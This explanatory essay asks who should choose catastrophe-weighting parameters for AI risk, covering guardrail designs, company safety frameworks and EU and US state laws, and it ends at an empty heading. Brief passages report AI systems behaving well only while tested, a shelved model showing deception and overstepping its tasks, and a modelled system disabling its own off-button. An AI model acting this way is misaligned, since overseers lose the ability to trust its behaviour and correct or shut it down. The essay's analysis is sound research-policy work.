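# Who should set the risk-aversion parameter for AI, and how to make the choice public

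## What a risk-aversion parameter is and what changes when it changes

A risk-aversion parameter is a number in a decision rule that sets how much more a rare large loss counts than its expected value. Regulators of dams, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have needed such numbers for decades, because these technologies are useful nearly all the time but could kill many people at once. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) worry about AI systems that help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help people acquire biological weapons, or escape human control. They point out that a company that decides to train or release such a system necessarily accepts some level of risk.

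Comparing probable benefits with an improbable disaster requires a number for how heavily the disaster counts ("the weight"). Changing the weight can reverse a decision even when everyone agrees about the facts. So it matters who chooses it, and whether a government sets it openly or leaves the choice to the companies.

### Expected value and what it leaves out

The usual starting point is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of 50 deaths comes to five expected deaths. Someone who judges options by expected value alone is risk-neutral, and considers one accident that kills 100 people as bad as 100 accidents that kill one person each.

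A single average doesn't show how widely the outcomes are spread. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with three bets. The first is a coin toss that wins you 10 or loses you 1. The second is a coin toss that wins you 1,000,010 or loses you 1,000,001. The third is a lottery with a million balls, one of which wins you 5.5 million while each of the others loses you 1. All three have an expected value of about 4.5, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same bet.

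In their everyday example, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think the chance of getting a table there is 50%. The mediocre restaurant takes reservations. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books a table at the mediocre one. They agree about the food and the odds, and differ only in how much the bad outcome bothers them.

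Economists have more exact terms for attitudes to risk when the outcomes are deaths. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) compare situations that have the same expected number of deaths and differ only in how bunched together the deaths are (one distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the other). Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less bunched situation, such as many small losses rather than one large loss with the same expected total. Catastrophe neutrality is indifference between the two situations, and catastrophe acceptance is a preference for the more bunched one.

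The US president and vice president fly on separate planes. If each plane crashes with probability p, flying together kills both with probability p, while flying apart kills exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p) and both with probability p². The expected number of deaths is 2p either way, but the country pays for separate planes to make losing both very unlikely. Others would accept the higher risk of losing everyone at once. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family of four should all board the same plane, since each member's chance of survival stays the same and it becomes very unlikely that some will be left to grieve for the others. Both preferences seem reasonable, and comparing expected deaths doesn't favor either.

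### The weight as an exponent

One simple way to put catastrophe aversion into a rule is to raise the number of deaths to a power. An accident with yearly probability p that kills N people then counts as

weighted harm = p × N^a

where a is the risk-aversion parameter. At a = 1 the formula gives ordinary expected deaths. Above 1 it expresses catastrophe aversion, and below 1 catastrophe acceptance. Regulators have also written the weight in other forms, such as limit lines and aversion factors, but the exponent shows the mechanism most plainly.

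Option X kills one person every year. Option Y has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. Y also brings a benefit equal to saving four lives a year. X's harm is 1 for any weight a, because 1 to any power is 1. Y's harm is 0.0001 × 10,000^a. The four lives are saved one at a time, so they count as four for any a.

| Weight (a) | Harm of X | Harm of Y | Y's harm minus its benefit | Better option |
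|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | Y |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | Y |
| about 1.17 | 1 | 5 | 1 | tie |
| 1.2 | 1 | 6.3 | 2.3 | X |
| 1.5 | 1 | 100 | 96 | X |

X and Y tie when Y's harm equals 5, which is X's single death plus the four lives that Y saves. Solving 0.0001 × 10,000^a = 5 gives a of about 1.17. The options and the engineers' estimates stay the same from the first row to the fourth.

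At a weight of 1.2, the rule selects X, even though X leaves the population four lives a year worse off than Y on average. In any year without the accident, the difference is five lives. Over a century without the accident, that adds up to 500 lives, and there is about a 99% chance that the accident would never happen in that time. A defender of X has to say that avoiding the remaining 1% chance is worth those 500 lives. That position is coherent, but it would be hard to defend to the 500 people who would die.

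The exponent also has a larger effect as accidents get larger. At 1.2, each death in an accident that kills 100 counts as about 2.5 deaths, and each death among 10,000 as about 6.3. Rheinberger and Treich discuss three problems devised by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, an even chance that 400 people die, and the certainty that 200 people die. Each has 200 expected deaths. With an exponent of 1.2, they score roughly 9,100, 660 and 580. Sunstein would put the 200-million problem first, but worries that in practice it would often come last.

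The exponent doesn't take into account who dies. Suppose two people are at risk and a coin is tossed. In one version, both live or both die; in another, one dies and the coin decides which; in a third, the same person dies however the coin lands. The expected number of deaths is one in each version. Any exponent above 1 ranks the first version worst and treats the other two as equal, although in the third a particular person is certain to die. Rheinberger and Treich cite an older finding that a society cannot have the fewest deaths, a fair spread of risk and the avoidance of catastrophes all at once. Raising the exponent does more to avoid catastrophes but sacrifices some of the other two goals.

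### Estimating a risk and weighing it

People arguing about dangerous technologies tend to mix up how likely the harm is, how unsure we are of that estimate, and how much the harm should count. Options X and Y help separate these three questions.

Two committee members could vote against Y for different reasons, and their votes alone would not show the difference. One might be risk-neutral but think the chance of the accident is nearer 1 in 1,500 than 1 in 10,000, which brings Y's harm to 6.7. The other might accept 1 in 10,000 and use a weight of 1.2. Better engineering data could change the first member's vote, because a risk-neutral person should accept Y at any chance below 1 in 2,000. The same data would change the second member's vote only if it put the chance below about 1 in 12,600.

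Doubt about the estimate is another separate matter. In decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), a decision "under risk" has known probabilities and a decision "under uncertainty" has unknown or partly known ones. Strictly speaking, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, though a component's long service record is a much firmer basis for an estimate than an expert's guess about a new design. Suppose the experts on Y will give only a range, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. With a weight of 1, Y's harm is then between 0.1 and 10, and whether Y is the better choice depends on where in that range it falls. An official who plans for the pessimistic end is building in a margin of safety. That is also a value judgement, but it is about how to deal with ignorance. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish this dislike of unknown probabilities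 (ambiguity aversion) from the dislike of very bad outcomes, and someone can easily have one without the other. Koessler and colleagues treat both as part of how to deal with uncertainty, which is convenient but obscures the fact that better estimates should shrink the margin of safety but are no reason to reduce the weight.

For very rare accidents, it may be impossible to estimate the probability well, because nobody can run Y for tens of thousands of years to count the disasters. Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be put to science but that science cannot answer, and the true chance of Y's accident is plausibly one of them. The weight, however, is not a question of fact. Even if someone ran Y for a million years and learned the exact probability, Nate and Kate could agree on every figure and still disagree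 about whether to build it.

Paté-Cornell (2025) draws much the same contrast in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*. The facts that an AI system supplies are generally verifiable, she writes, but there is no "right" risk attitude. One of her cases shows how easily the two mix. A woman's mammogram and needle biopsy came back negative apart from some fuzziness in the image, and an AI system recommended a surgical test. She refused, partly because she knew her own health and family history and partly because she was less risk-averse than the system. Twenty-five years later she was free of cancer, and Paté-Cornell calls her decision the right one. Her family history bears on the probability that she had cancer, and her later health is weak evidence about that probability, but it is not evidence about whether she was right to be less risk-averse than the system.

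A serious objection is that rationality might settle the weight even though experiments cannot. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two standard arguments for maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. One derives the rule from axioms about consistent preference, and the other holds that people who follow it do better in the long run. Neither forces the weight to be 1. The axioms require someone to maximise the expectation of some measure of value, but they leave open whether 10,000 deaths together are exactly 10,000 times as bad as one. The formula p × N^a is an expected-utility rule for any value of a. Paté-Cornell works within this framework and measures risk attitude by how sharply the utility curve bends (minus its second derivative divided by its first). For the exponent rule, with outcomes counted in lives, that ratio is (a − 1)/N, and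 a person can pick any a without inconsistency. The long-run argument doesn't apply to an accident expected once in 10,000 years, because nobody now alive will live long enough for the outcomes to average out.

Surveys can find out which weight people prefer, and the results so far lean against catastrophe aversion. Deciding what a rule should contain, given those preferences, takes a further judgement.

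Part of the case for a high weight may also be factual. Losing two-thirds of a country's population would wreck hospitals, farms and government, and many survivors would then die. Those later deaths belong in N, and an analyst who also raises the weight because of them counts them twice.

### The weight nobody chose

Although the weight is so contestable, there is no way to do without one. Any rule or decision that compares small harms with large ones is equivalent to using some weight, even if nobody wrote it down. We call this its implied weight.

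The most common implied weight is 1. In standard cost-benefit analysis, officials multiply the expected number of deaths by a monetary value per statistical life, which was about $8 million at the US Environmental Protection Agency when Rheinberger and Treich were writing. Options X and Y would each count as a cost of $8 million a year, with nothing added for the possibility of 10,000 deaths. Rheinberger and Treich call the method "clearly catastrophe neutral". Using the word "risk" can also imply a weight of 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many disciplines have used it to mean probability multiplied by severity since an influential American reactor study of 1975, often with deaths as the measure of severity. A minister who asks for the option with the lowest risk and receives a ranking by expected deaths has applied a weight of 1, probably without knowing it.

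We can also infer an agency's weight from its decisions. An agency that accepts the figures for X and Y acts as if its weight were above 1.17 if it rejects Y, and below 1.17 if it approves Y. Postponing the decision while X keeps running amounts to choosing X. A single decision gives only a bound on the weight, and only if we know which probability the agency believed. An agency with no catastrophe aversion might still reject Y because its estimate was pessimistic.

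AI systems that make choices also have unstated attitudes to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models either an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, or a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, well below its expected value of 10. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which they count as risk-neutral. Most of the leading models of 2026 showed the same shift toward risk neutrality, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious. As they acknowledge, even-odds bets over tokens reveal little about how a model would treat a tiny chance of mass death, but the results show that a system can have a risk attitude that nobody specified. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) addresses a different subject from society's attitude to catastrophe. It proposes training AI systems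 to be averse to gambling with resources themselves. Such systems would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, and so would prefer a small safe payment to a risky rebellion.

The companies that build these systems have implied weights too, though these are hard to work out. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most of the companies express how much risk they will accept through capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats each threshold in one company's policy as an implicit risk tolerance, and adds that the company will operate with a tolerance even if it never states one. Koessler and colleagues write that judgements about the value of a life, or about caution under uncertainty, are "currently being made implicitly" when companies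 develop and release models.

To work out the weight from a company's tolerance, one would also need to know how much less likely a harm must become before the company will tolerate it at ten times the size. A weight of 1 requires a tenfold drop in probability, a weight of 1.2 requires a drop of about sixteenfold, and a weight of 2, which matches the squared term in the Dutch nuclear limit, requires a hundredfold drop. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely it was to do so, so outsiders lack the figures for this calculation.

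## Finding where the weight is set in AI systems, and by whom

Some researchers, unlike the companies, have written attitudes to risk into formulas that anyone can read. The three designs below are research proposals, not products, but they show what to look for. In each, someone has to supply a number that data alone cannot settle, and the number's name may be unhelpful or misleading.

### A guardrail that blocks risky actions

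*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action an AI system proposes, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* points out that ordinary safety tests are only spot checks. A system might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

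The difficulty is that several theories about the world may fit the data and still disagree about the harm. Bengio and colleagues compare them to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows who. A majority vote could drown out the member who is right. Always following the most pessimistic member avoids that, but then a single crank could veto everything. Their compromise is to drop the implausible theories and follow the most pessimistic of the rest:

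1. Give each theory a probability in light of the data so far.
2. Sort the theories from most to least probable.
3. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, meaning its own probability plus those of all the theories above it.
4. Find the highest chance of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.
5. Block the action if that chance exceeds a threshold C.

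Here is an invented example with three theories.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Probability as a fraction of the running total | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.33 | 2% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.1 | 30% |

With C at 5% and α at 0.2, the guardrail keeps theories 1 and 2, the worst prediction is 2%, and the action goes ahead. With α at 0.05, it keeps all three theories, the worst prediction is 30%, and it blocks the action. A simple average over the theories gives 3.7%, which would let the action through. Lowering C to 1% would block the action even with α at 0.2.

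Someone has to choose both C and α, and the two choices are of different kinds. α expresses caution about rival theories, which is a dislike of unknown probabilities rather than the weight. Choosing α is also partly a factual matter. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory will stay on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the probability that the true theory had at the start. Nobody knows that starting probability, so it has to be guessed. Someone who chooses to accept a 5% chance of losing the true theory, and guesses that it started at 1 in 1,000, needs an α below 0.00005.

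The guardrail was tested in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten levers and learns how much reward each one gives. Any reward above a certain level sets off an explosion that ends the game, to imitate a business whose profits conflict with safety. Over 10,000 games, an α close to 1 blocked few actions and led to many deaths, while an α close to 0 blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. Allowing more risk increased the reward up to a point, but at C = 10% the most permissive settings earned less because so many games ended early.

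The experiment also included a guardrail that was given the true theory, and even this one let the agent die often at C = 10%. C limits the risk of each action, and a 10% risk on each of 25 moves gives a 93% chance of an explosion. A public authority would probably think in terms of risk per year. An AI system that took a million actions a day, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of harm, would have about a 63% chance of causing harm within a day. Anyone who proposes a value for C therefore has to say how many actions it will cover.

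The guardrail also treats harm as yes-or-no. An action that might kill one person faces the same threshold, C, as one that might kill a million, and the action's benefits don't enter the calculation. A designer could set a separate threshold for each of several grades of harm, and the gaps between the thresholds would then determine the weight. For instance, if harms ten times as large had to be twenty times less likely, the exponent would be about 1.3. Bengio and colleagues leave the values of C and α open, and list excessive caution among the unsolved problems.

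### An objective that counts human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put the attitude to risk into the AI system's goal itself, rather than into a guardrail that restrains a system pursuing some other goal. Their system would try to keep people able to pursue whatever goals they might have, without guessing which ones they actually have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, rebuilt the formulas on stated axioms.

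The calculation starts with one person. For every goal the person could have, the system estimates the chance of reaching it and raises that chance to a power ζ (zeta). It then adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum to get the person's power in bits. Someone who can freely choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, and someone with eight to choose from has 3. The exponent ζ gives more weight to reliable options. At ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favor, four options that each work half the time give 0 bits, less than the 1 bit from two options that always work.

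The next step combines people by adding 2^(−ξ × bits) for each person to a total that measures disempowerment. Someone with no choices left adds 1, and someone with a lot of power adds almost nothing. The parameter ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. Heitzig and Potham prove that taking away one person's last bit of choice outweighs any gain to k other people who also started with 1 bit, as long as k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. This protects one person against the gains of one other at ξ = 1, of three others at ξ = 2, and of everyone else on Earth at ξ = 33. They concede that an aversion to inequality this strong may look extreme.

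Two more parameters deal with time and chance. Raising η (eta) makes the system prefer a smooth path of human power over time to one with peaks and troughs. Raising ρ (rho) makes it prefer certainty. An even chance of ending up with 0 or 2 bits of long-term power is worth the same as a certain 0.68 bits at ρ = 1, but only 0.33 bits at ρ = 3.

The weight turns out to be hidden in these last two parameters. Suppose there is a probability p that N people lose all choice at once, while everyone else keeps so much power that they add almost nothing to the total. For a single moment in time, the 2026 objective then comes down to minimising

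p × N^(η × ρ)

This is the exponent rule for weighted harm, with a = η × ρ. The name of η, the "intertemporal inequality aversion parameter", gives an official little reason to look for catastrophe aversion there. The 2025 version had no ρ. Its exponent was η alone, which had to be greater than 1, so the system was always averse to catastrophe. The 2026 version requires only that η and ρ be positive. An engineer who set η to 0.5 and ρ to 1 would, perhaps unintentionally, get a system that prefers one large disaster to many small ones with the same expected total.

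The axioms allow ρ to be positive or negative, or allow a plain average with no ρ. Heitzig and Potham pick the positive case because they want the system to reduce uncertainty. A computer can work out the objective step by step from one moment to the next only if ρ = 1, which gives engineers a reason to pick 1 that is unrelated to how bad catastrophes are.

Another parameter sets how single-mindedly the system pursues the objective. Heitzig and Potham advise against setting it to the maximum, because their measure almost certainly misses something important about power. They also find that, in a simple model, the system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, which is another reason to choose the parameters carefully at the start.

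### A rule for how much to rely on AI advice

In both of these designs, the builder of the AI system would presumably choose the numbers. An organisation that only uses AI also has numbers to choose. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, considers an organisation that blends two recommendations, one from an AI system and one from an established process it has already checked. If the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares, the established process recommends 40%, and the AI's recommendation gets a quarter of the weight, the fund puts in 50%.

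The AI's share of the say is whatever gives the highest expected return after subtracting four penalties:

- the riskiness of the final decision
- the AI's share of the say, multiplied by a measure called Belief-at-Risk
- the distance between the final decision and the established recommendation
- the cost of human review

Each penalty has a multiplier that sets how much it counts. Dixon calls the multipliers "governance appetite" and treats them as choices for management, not as technical settings. An organisation that wants to be more careful can raise the multiplier on Belief-at-Risk without changing the AI model.

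In Dixon's simulations of an investment fund whose AI broke down partway through, this cautious rule cut the fund's worst fall from about 35% to 12.5% and turned an average yearly loss of 2.5% into a gain of 5.6%. With a perfect AI, the rule reduced yearly growth from 8.9% to 6.1%.

Belief-at-Risk multiplies three quantities: how spread out the organisation's beliefs are, one plus a measure of how fast they are changing, and the expected loss. Its main "governance appetite" parameter is a multiplier that, when raised, makes all losses count for more in the same proportion. This reduces reliance on the AI without adding any catastrophe aversion. Catastrophe aversion could enter only through the figure the organisation assigns to each loss or through the separate penalty for risky decisions.

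Oddly, Belief-at-Risk can also fall as an organisation becomes more certain that it faces a harmful situation. Suppose there are only two possible situations, a harmless one and one that would cost L, and the organisation's beliefs are steady. When it thinks the bad situation has a 50% chance, Belief-at-Risk is 0.5 × L. When it becomes 99% sure of the bad situation, the measure drops to about 0.08 × L, because its beliefs are no longer spread out. The organisation would then have to rely on the penalty for risky decisions to keep it cautious. Dixon says other measures could replace this one, and an organisation should probably use a different one for rare disasters.

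### What the companies' frameworks say

None of these parameters governs the large commercial models. The closest thing to a public statement for those models is the safety framework, in which a company explains how it will keep catastrophic risks acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish these frameworks, and twelve did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, graded all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

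The scores run from 0%, for no mention of a subject, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency. Phrases like "may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company could score well while breaking its promises, and careful practices missing from its framework would not raise its score. SaferAI had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework.

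The table scores each company on stating a risk tolerance (the most risk it will accept) and on consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators about it. The overall score averages three parts, two of which appear in the next columns. The table omits the third, for giving both the size and the probability of the harm as figures, because every company scored 0% on it.

| Company | Stating a tolerance, overall | Describing it in words | Adding a probability | Consulting the public or regulators |
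|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 8% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 28% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 3% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 8% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 8% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 17% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 12% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

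Google DeepMind's 10% for consultation is generous, because it earned the score by mentioning high-quality research and information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public. Anthropic's scores are for a May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

Some of the better frameworks name the harms they are meant to prevent. Meta lists outcomes that it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An attack that killed 500 people would meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. Neither company says how unlikely such an event has to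 be before it will release a model, so the figures only show which disasters each company has in mind. Google DeepMind says outright that its thresholds for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, have no explicit criteria for acceptable risk.

Some frameworks also let the accepted risk depend on competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses allowing them to judge their safeguards against what rivals do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer built dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic itself would add little to the danger, and it might then lower its requirements. That is reasonable when considering one company's added risk, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the accepted risk for all of them.

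Risk thresholds can also change. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already passed the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. It's often unclear who inside a company makes the final decision. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and only OpenAI and Naver described a well-defined board committee for AI risk.

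The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that flexible documents may help companies learn. These are fair reasons for being vague about methods, but weaker ones for leaving out the probability, since a company could state a provisional limit and revise it later.

### Who judges acceptability under the law

Laws on AI increasingly refer to acceptable risk, but they mostly leave the judgement to the developer. Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that affect access to jobs, education or public services. It requires the risks that remain after all precautions to be "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't give a figure for acceptable risk.

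In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) asked who would judge whether a risk was acceptable under the draft Act. By default, companies would certify their own compliance, using technical standards written mainly by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. The adopted Act keeps self-assessment for most high-risk uses. A committee drafting a technical standard may therefore have more day-to-day influence on acceptable risk than the legislators who wrote the law.

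The European Commission's draft would have required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no mention of cost. Read literally, that leaves nobody a weight to choose. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that when the Commission read the same phrase that way for medical devices, the organisations that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told manufacturers to go on comparing costs and risks, but to "create a separate document for that purpose". The manufacturers still had a weight, but regulators could no longer see it. For AI, the European Parliament proposed "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and a role for outside stakeholders where relevant. The adopted text calls for reducing risks as far as "technically feasible".

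Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's code of practice. A signatory writes its own framework, including its proposed criteria for acceptable risk, and sends it to the EU's AI Office. The Office can judge the framework against the code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law thus discourages companies from publishing a number, because strict commitments expose them to more fines than vague ones.

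The state did set one threshold itself. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers one accident that kills sixty people but not sixty accidents that kill one person each. This is a crude form of catastrophe aversion, and it determines which harms a framework must address but not how likely those harms are allowed to be.

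This approach fits the advice California's governor received. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that the state balance benefits against "material risks" and follow a principle of "trust but verify", relying on transparency and outside checks. It took no position on particular bills.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *New York RAISE Act*, from the trade publication The Paypers (November 2026), reports that from 1 January 2027 New York will require developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers,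 starting in 2028. Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but they don't by themselves give the auditor a publicly chosen level of risk to audit against.

### Two decisions in late 2026

A company's private standard can stop a model's release. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026) described OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

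This is good evidence that OpenAI has a standard and will give up a launch to keep to it. It is much weaker evidence of how heavily OpenAI weighs risk, since OpenAI could equally have refused because it estimated the risk to be high, or because a model that ignores instructions makes a poor product. OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and nobody outside could have forced it to decide otherwise.

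Two months later, on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). Companies would move a limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text; a lower score means better prediction.

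Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He said it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward and can make them more capable without making them better at predicting text.

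Kaplan's objections concern how ability is measured, and a better measure might answer them. But a perplexity limit only caps ability. Someone would still have to decide what chance of disaster is tolerable at that level and which safeguards count as "adequate". Under the proposal, the companies would decide this by agreement. That would at least stop each of them from using a less careful rival as an excuse, but the industry would still be choosing how much risk to accept.

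### Where each number sits

| Place | Number or standard | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail of Bengio and colleagues | Threshold C for the chance of harm per action; α for caution about rival theories | Left open; in practice, whoever builds or runs the guardrail |
| Human-power objective of Heitzig and Potham | ξ for inequality between people; η for inequality over time; ρ for uncertainty; η × ρ acts as the weight | The system's designers |
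| Delegation rule of Dixon | Four penalty multipliers ("governance appetite") | Managers of the organisation that uses the AI |
| Company safety frameworks | Descriptions of severe harm, some with figures for deaths or damage; no maximum probability | Each company |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable"; no figure | Usually the provider, guided by standards bodies |
| EU code of practice | Criteria for acceptable risk in the company's framework | The signatory company, subject to review by the AI Office |
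| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident; no maximum probability | The state sets the size of harm; the company sets the acceptable risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company's published framework | The company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company's framework, with yearly audits from 2028 | The company, checked by independent auditors |
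| GPT-6.1 Astra decision | Unpublished standard for alignment tests | OpenAI |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Limits on ability, possibly measured by perplexity; "adequate" safeguards | AI companies, by agreement |

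## Deciding whether governments should make the choice

Developers currently choose most of the numbers in the table above. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually choose them instead. They call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, which are stated maximums for the probability of a defined harm. Thresholds for harms of different sizes together determine a weight, so the claim applies to the weight too. The claim mixes the question of who has the right to decide with the question of who is likely to decide well. A legitimate government might pick a bad number even when a company with no right to impose its choice on the public would pick a sensible one.

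In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a US federal law, OpenAI agrees in principle that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. But its plan leaves the decision to release a model with the developer. A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate the most capable models and recommend precautions. It could not approve or block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to explain why the remaining risks are "appropriately managed", but OpenAI proposes no maximum probability for checking that explanation. Someone can therefore want governments to write the rules and still want companies to choose that maximum.

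### The case for a public choice

If an AI model causes harm, most of the people hurt would be people who did not choose its risk-aversion parameter. For example, if a model helps someone build a biological weapon, its developer has already collected the revenue, and the people who die are outsiders. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have better incentives than companies when an activity harms outsiders in this way.

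Outsiders also get much of the benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that fundamental scientific advances may not show up in a company's revenue. A company that ignored the same share of the harm and the benefit, say nine-tenths, would still compare the two in the right proportion. But the shares would match only by coincidence, which looks especially unlikely for catastrophes because a company can't lose more than it owns.

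Developers also gain from a lenient number. A developer who has spent months on a model and whose rival is about to launch one will find it easier to believe the risk is acceptable. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) compares this pressure to the cost-cutting at BP before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A limit set in advance by someone else is harder for developers to relax.

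A public limit also gives companies a reason to understate their risk estimates. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the honest estimate is 1 in 8,000, the company can meet it by lowering its estimate by a fifth, which is well within the uncertainty of any figure for a rare disaster. Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking a possible attack into stages and giving each stage to a different assessor, so that nobody can steer the overall estimate. They add that regulators may have to make their own estimates. Checking companies' estimates is a real burden of setting a public limit, and a government that can't manage it will end up checking only paperwork.

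If each company picks its own number, the least cautious one can also create most of the risk. Suppose three companies run systems that could each cause the same accident. Company A tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, company B 1 in 20,000 and company C 1 in a million. Company A accounts for about 95% of the total risk. If company C spent heavily to get from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the public would gain less than from a 1% cut in company A's risk.

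Governments, however, are not very consistent. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. One argument for letting companies choose different weights is that nobody knows the right one, so a single number could impose the same mistake on everyone. But we couldn't learn from the results which choice is better, because nobody will observe enough catastrophes to compare the three companies.

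The last argument is that voters can remove a government. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that a handful of AI companies may soon make, in effect, decisions that millions of people used to make separately. They note that if a US president takes more risks than the public likes, voters can replace the president or other elected bodies can step in.

Elections are a weak check on this number, though. Nobody can vote on a risk limit separately from taxes and schools. If a government loosens a limit and so adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of disaster, the added chance over a four-year term is about 0.04%. Voters would see the economic benefits straight away and would almost certainly not see the disaster before the next election. After an accident, the same incentives could push a government to overreact. Company executives don't obviously look further ahead than governments do, but that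 doesn't make elections a better check.

A democracy can offer a procedure for choosing the number. Seger and colleagues describe the aim of such a procedure as legitimacy, meaning that people accept the process as fair and well considered even if they dislike the result. Legitimacy requires the government to say what number it chose and why. If an agency keeps its number secret, voters can't hold it to account any more than they can a company.

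### Reasons to distrust governments with it

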